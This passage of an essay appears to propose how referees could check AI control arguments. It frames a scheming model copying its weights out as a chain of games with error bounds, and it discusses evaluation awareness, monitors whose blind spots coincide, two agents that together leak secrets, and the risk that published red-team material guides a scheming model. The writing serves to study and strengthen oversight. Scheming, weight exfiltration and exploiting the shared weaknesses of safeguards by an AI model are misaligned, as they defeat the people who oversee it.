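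The delay also made METR's judgement easier, because in both March and May METR relied partly on what had happened since Anthropic released Opus 4.6. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence yet, and can't get it for a model that only its own staff use. SiliconANGLE reports that by August Anthropic's employees were heavily using an unreleased system, known only as Model 2, that was more capable than anything the company had offered to the public.

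## What would a referee need in order to check an argument built on a control evaluation?

METR's reviewers had no standard form of argument to check. A referee of a security proof can check it one game hop at a time, and developers could write control arguments in the same form. A referee could then see which steps depend on data, which depend on judgement, and how much each step might add to the risk.

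### A control argument as a chain of games

The following chain is an illustration made for this text, not an established method. Suppose a company wants a model to work on software projects under a fixed protocol, and the unacceptable outcome is that the model copies its weights to an outside computer. Each project is one play of the game, and the adversary wins if the weights get out during it.

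- In Game 0, a scheming model works on a real project.
- In Game 1, the model follows the red team's most damaging attack policy instead of its own plans. Everything else stays the same.
- In Game 2, the model follows the same attack policy in the test setting, with test projects and dummy weights.
- Game 3 replaces the true failure rate in the test setting with the rate the evaluators observed.

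Let p0, p1 and p2 be the adversary's chances of winning Games 0, 1 and 2, and let p̂ be the share of test runs it won. The company wants to know p0 but can observe only p̂. One equation connects them:

p0 = p̂ + (p2 − p̂) + (p1 − p2) + (p0 − p1)

The equation is always true, because everything on the right except p0 cancels. If the three brackets are at most ε3, ε2 and ε1, then

p0 ≤ p̂ + ε3 + ε2 + ε1

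Suppose the red team fails in all 299 independent test runs. Then p̂ is zero and, by the calculation for clean runs, ε3 is 1%, so the measured bound is 1%. Suppose the company also judges that the attack might succeed up to 2 percentage points more often in real use than in the test, and that a real schemer might succeed up to 5 points more often than the red team. The bound on the risk is then 1% + 2% + 5% = 8% per project.

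Only the 1% is supported by mathematics, and it holds with 95% confidence. The remaining 5% chance of a misleading record doesn't belong in the sum, because it is the failure rate of the testing method rather than of the protocol.

The other two terms are judgements. A program could check the addition, as programs already check cryptographic proofs, but the serious mistakes are likely to be in the numbers people put into it.

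In the hop from Game 0 to Game 1, a control argument also has to replace the adversary, using a red team in place of the model. Shoup's proofs have no such hop. Their adversary stays the same while the game around it changes, so the bound on a hop can cover every adversary in the class. Using a red team introduces an error that matters only if the red team attacks less well than the model would. Otherwise, p0 − p1 is zero or negative, and ε1 can be zero.

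Korbak and colleagues' 2025 sketch of a control safety case rests on similar claims. The hops also roughly match three conditions that Kaur sets for any safety evaluation: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent real use, and the system must be robust beyond the cases tested.

Writing the terms side by side shows where more work would help. With 2,995 clean runs instead of 299, the measured bound would fall from 1% to 0.1%, but the total would fall only from 8% to 7.1%. A company with money for ten times as many runs should probably spend it on a second red team instead.

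### Where the judged errors come from

A developer can sometimes replace part of a judgement with a count. Suppose a review of 1,000 past projects finds 20 that needed a tool the test setting lacks. If the test matches real use on all the others, the Difference Lemma limits ε2 to about 2%, even if the attack always succeeds on those 20. The referee can check the count and concentrate on whether the test matches the remaining projects. But the past projects show only how often an honest model needed the missing tool, and a scheming model might find reasons to ask for it more often.

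Developers have also begun to measure whether models notice the difference between a test and real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares ordinary safety tests with simulations of real use. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the model's rates in the simulations were within 2.6 times its rates in actual use, much closer than in traditional tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to get around the model's safety training. But the report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so although a large gap shows that a test is unrealistic, finding no gap is much weaker evidence that it is realistic.

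The 5% is harder to justify. It can be read as the chance that the model has an attack that the red team missed. Even if that attack always worked, p0 could then exceed p1 by at most 5 percentage points. Nobody has a collection of scheming models from which to estimate this chance, but a developer could check how often its own past evaluations missed an attack. If new red teams re-examined 20 protocols that had passed and broke one, there would be some evidence for the figure.

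The 5% might be generous to the developer, since roughly a quarter of the image defences that Croce and Hein retested lost over ten percentage points. A referee could reasonably use 15% instead, which would bring the total to 18%.

Balesni and colleagues list further assumptions that the four games leave out. One is that the safeguards stay as effective as they were in the test, even though reviewers get bored and attackers learn. Another is that nobody steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere without the safeguards. A third is that the developer has thought of every unacceptable outcome. The first two could be added to the argument as extra steps, each with its own error term, but the third can't, because the win condition has to be defined before anyone can calculate the chance of winning.

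### What the developer would submit

A referee needs enough information to reconstruct each game and challenge each hop. That requires at least seven things, and every one of them has caused trouble in cryptography or machine learning when it was missing or wrong:

| Part of the submission | What the referee needs to know | A past problem |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model version, its tools and permissions, the safeguards and the people who operate them | A proof about Bluetooth described a slightly different procedure |
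| Adversary | The red team's knowledge, skills, time, computing power and number of attempts | Two readings of one theorem about NMAC gave guarantees that differed by a factor of a billion |
| Win condition | The exact event that counts as failure, and any harmless substitute for it | The rules of the image game were wrong for about one attacked picture in ten |
| Unit of play | Whether a rate refers to a task, a project or the whole period of use | One comparison gave one attack 392 attempts and the other a single attempt |
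| Score | The number of runs and failures, the confidence limit, and the usefulness under the same protocol | Errors by judges made two equally vulnerable systems look different |
| Assumptions | The size and source of each error term, and a test that could refute it | OCB2 did not always meet a condition that its proof relied on |
| Replication material | The code, test tasks, attack policies and records of the runs | Researchers spent five times longer rebuilding image defences than attacking them |

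*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that lacked some of these parts. The reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the argument, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above a billion dollars. They couldn't tell whether "the AI model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They still considered the argument unusually explicit compared with what most developers publish.

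The same review shows how a referee can test an assumption without running the model. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. The crash required only privileged access and a failure of the usual checks, not stealth.

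Some entries need more detail than the table suggests. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how an environment will change, recommends that comparable safety studies state who had the authority to intervene and what counted as a recovery. A control evaluation needs the same information because, if a reviewer catches a model halfway through copying its weights, one evaluator might record a success for the protocol and another a failure.

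The submission should also include doubts that the developer considered and rejected. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater's rationale, underlying assumption and severity, particularly when the developer dismisses it, so that a reviewer can check why. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for an imaginary company, RobotCorp. One of them is that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond, which is rated as high severity and marked "acknowledged, unresolved".

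Finally, the argument needs an expiry date or a condition that would end it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that developers deliberately improve many of the abilities that DeepMind's argument assumed its model lacked. Similarly, a value of ε1 that was reasonable for the model the red team tested may be too small for its successor.

### Can results for the parts be combined?

A company would prefer to test each safeguard once and calculate the risk for any combination. The four-game chain already adds several results together. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) apply a similar rule, called the sum of doubts, to part of an argument about cyberattacks. If a conclusion needs several claims to be true, the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims. In their example, seven components each need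 about 99.3% confidence to support a conclusion with 95% confidence.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues also try multiplying the confidence levels, which gives almost the same answer in this case. They write that both methods assume the claims are independent, but only multiplication requires this. Adding the doubts gives a valid bound however they are related, because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances. However, the bound is often too weak to be useful. If four components are each 75% reliable, their doubts add up to 100%, so their guaranteed joint reliability is zero.

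Developers who multiply the failure rates of safeguards that back each other up will underestimate the chance that all of them fail if the safeguards share a blind spot. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 10% if they always coincide.

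For AI systems, the second case may be closer to the truth. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, they both failed on 90% of the missions where either failed. Their failures were less correlated when the second agent used a different model. The experiment measured ordinary mistakes, and a scheming model could cause more joint failures by looking for weaknesses that several safeguards share. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so a measurement of how often two older monitors fail together may not hold for their replacements.

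Testing the parts together is the obvious remedy. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often combinations of agents succeeded, then calculated the lowest overall reliability consistent with those measurements. With more of these joint measurements, the reliability they could guarantee for a four-stage system rose from about 25% to 41%. They also prove that fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence between agents, a common shortcut, can fail badly. If the model is wrong, more data makes the result look more precise without making it more accurate.

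Suppose one AI agent can read a company's secrets but can't send messages, and another can send messages but can't read the secrets. Neither can leak the secrets alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the general point that two agents can reach a forbidden result together even if neither could alone. Authenticated encryption can fail in the same way when its component methods are combined badly.

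Repeating a safe system many times can also make it unsafe. Koblitz and Menezes describe several encryption schemes with security proofs for a single user. If an attacker only needs to break into any one of n accounts, the best attacks are n times faster than the best known attacks on a single user. A proof for one user therefore guarantees much less security for a service with a million users.

A referee needs to know which parts of the risk repeat with each project and which don't. In the four-game example, adding the 8% limit over 12 projects gives 96%, which guarantees almost nothing. But if the 5% is the chance that the model has an attack the red team missed, it should count only once, because the model either has the attack or doesn't. The total is then 5% + 12 × 3% = 41%.

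Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer another way to extrapolate. They used the queries most likely to produce bad behaviour in a small test to forecast the risk across up to a thousand times as many queries. This should help with failures that occur by chance, but it provides less assurance about a scheming model, which would choose when to misbehave.

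Combining published results can spread mistakes too. Koblitz and Menezes mention a flaw in the proof for a signature scheme called XMSS-T. The designers of another scheme, SPHINCS+, had relied on that proof, so they claimed too much in their own theorem until they corrected it. If developers start to borrow each other's control results, each submission will have to list the borrowed results so that somebody can trace the consequences of an error.

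### Would the numbers mislead people?

An 8% limit looks like a measurement even though seven of the eight points came from judgement. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues left numerical estimates out of the main part of their review because the necessary probabilities were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing. They used verbal grades instead. For example, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's test tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about real use.

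A single number can also make several different problems look like one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared measures of evaluation awareness in open models and found that they were only weakly correlated. A developer might reduce one kind of awareness and lower ε2 accordingly, while the other kinds remain unchanged.

These are good reasons not to treat the total as a forecast. But without the numbers, readers are likely to remember the measured 1% and forget the rest. The sum shows that the unmeasured part could be seven times as large. A developer can give ranges instead of single figures, or leave ε1 unspecified and state how small it would have to be for the conclusion to hold. If the company accepts at most 5% per project, the other terms leave only 2% for ε1, the difference between the schemer and the red team.

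The allowances might also be too small. Suppose a referee is 90% sure that 5% is enough and 95% sure that 2% is enough. The chance that at least one allowance is too small is then at most 15%, so the referee can be at least 85% sure of the 8% limit. If an allowance is too small, the risk could be as high as 100%. If the measured 1% is correct, the overall chance of failure could therefore be as high as 0.85 × 8% + 0.15 × 100%, or about 22%. Shlegeris and Greenblatt make a similar allowance when they guess that a reported risk below 1% might mean a true risk of 5% to 20%.

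Koblitz and Menezes prefer the word "argument" to "proof", and their reasons apply even more strongly here than in cryptography. They object to "proof" partly because it suggests complete certainty, and partly because outsiders expect a proof to be so technical that only specialists should question it. Any well-educated person can try to understand and challenge an argument. The weakest parts of a control argument are claims about people, companies and tests, and a security guard or an auditor might spot a problem with them that a mathematician would miss.

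The total also doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable. Rogaway leaves that decision to the user of a concrete security bound, but the people who would bear the risk from an AI model are often not its users. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites the principle in British safety regulation that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. By that standard, 8% would be too high if the company could afford the second red team that would reduce it to 5%.

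### Would developers write for the form?

Any standard format gives authors something to optimise. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. The easiest way to lower the total in a control argument is to leave out a hop. Barrett, Fox and colleagues noticed the same incentive in safety cases, where each extra uncertain claim lowers the calculated confidence, so more thorough cases tend to look worse.

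Splitting a hop into smaller steps doesn't have to raise the total. If the difference between Games 0 and 1 is at most 5%, an author can divide it into two steps of 2% and 3%. The total rises only if splitting the hop exposes an error that the shorter argument ignored, or if the author adds a safety margin at every step. A referee should therefore be suspicious of a short chain with a low total.

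Referees can also list the routes to disaster themselves before reading the developer's analysis. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues advise this, and advise reviewers to work individually before discussing the routes as a group. If the developer had left out a risk on the referees' list, such as stolen weights, it would then have to explain why. But six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on one round of review with little input from DeepMind, and a developer in a hurry to release a model may not wait that long.

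### Is it too early to fix the definitions?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that methods for building safety cases for advanced AI are at an early stage, so a format adopted now would almost certainly contain mistakes. Rogaway's experience suggests that early mistakes are normal and that a good definition is valuable despite them. In his work on distributing secret keys, he and his colleagues had to define which two sessions were communicating with each other. Their first definition worked but seemed to focus on irrelevant details. He regretted the second almost immediately, and a third replaced it. People could find these problems only because they had a written definition to criticise.

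Rogaway also advises keeping definitions of basic building blocks simple and pessimistic, even if more complicated definitions would be more realistic. Control evaluations follow this advice when they show the red team the whole protocol, but not when they limit the attacker to a particular model's skill. The submission therefore has to state which pessimistic assumptions the evaluators made and which they dropped.

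One remaining danger is that a bad definition written into law may take years to change, whereas cryptographers can replace one by publishing a better one. Another is that people can get attached to the wrong goal. Rogaway worked on protocols that prove to Alice that Bob was present a moment ago, although this doesn't show whether he is still there. He came to think the goal was nearly pointless, and was struck by how little that seemed to bother people. Both dangers are reasons to start with a voluntary format with version numbers, so that a referee can say which version a developer followed.

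### Can a referee check secret safeguards?

A submission with full replication material would be a useful guide for a scheming model if it ended up in that model's training data.

How much secrecy the argument needs depends on how the evaluators ran the test. If the red team knew the whole protocol, the measured bound already covers a model that knows it too, so secrecy only adds a margin of safety. But if the developer says that publishing the design would make the protocol unsafe, the score depends on secrecy. The submission should then state that assumption and include an error term for the chance that the model learns the design. Unpublished attacks are a better reason for caution about publishing, since a model or an outsider might develop them into attacks the red team had not tried.

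Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest controlled disclosure, in which the developer publishes the argument, states where it has withheld evidence and what role that evidence plays, and shows the evidence to trusted reviewers. In the four-game example, the public version could include the games, the win condition, the number of runs and all the error terms, while only the reviewers would see the attack policies and the code. Outsiders could then check the addition and dispute the 5%, but they would have to take the reviewers' word that the red team had really tried.
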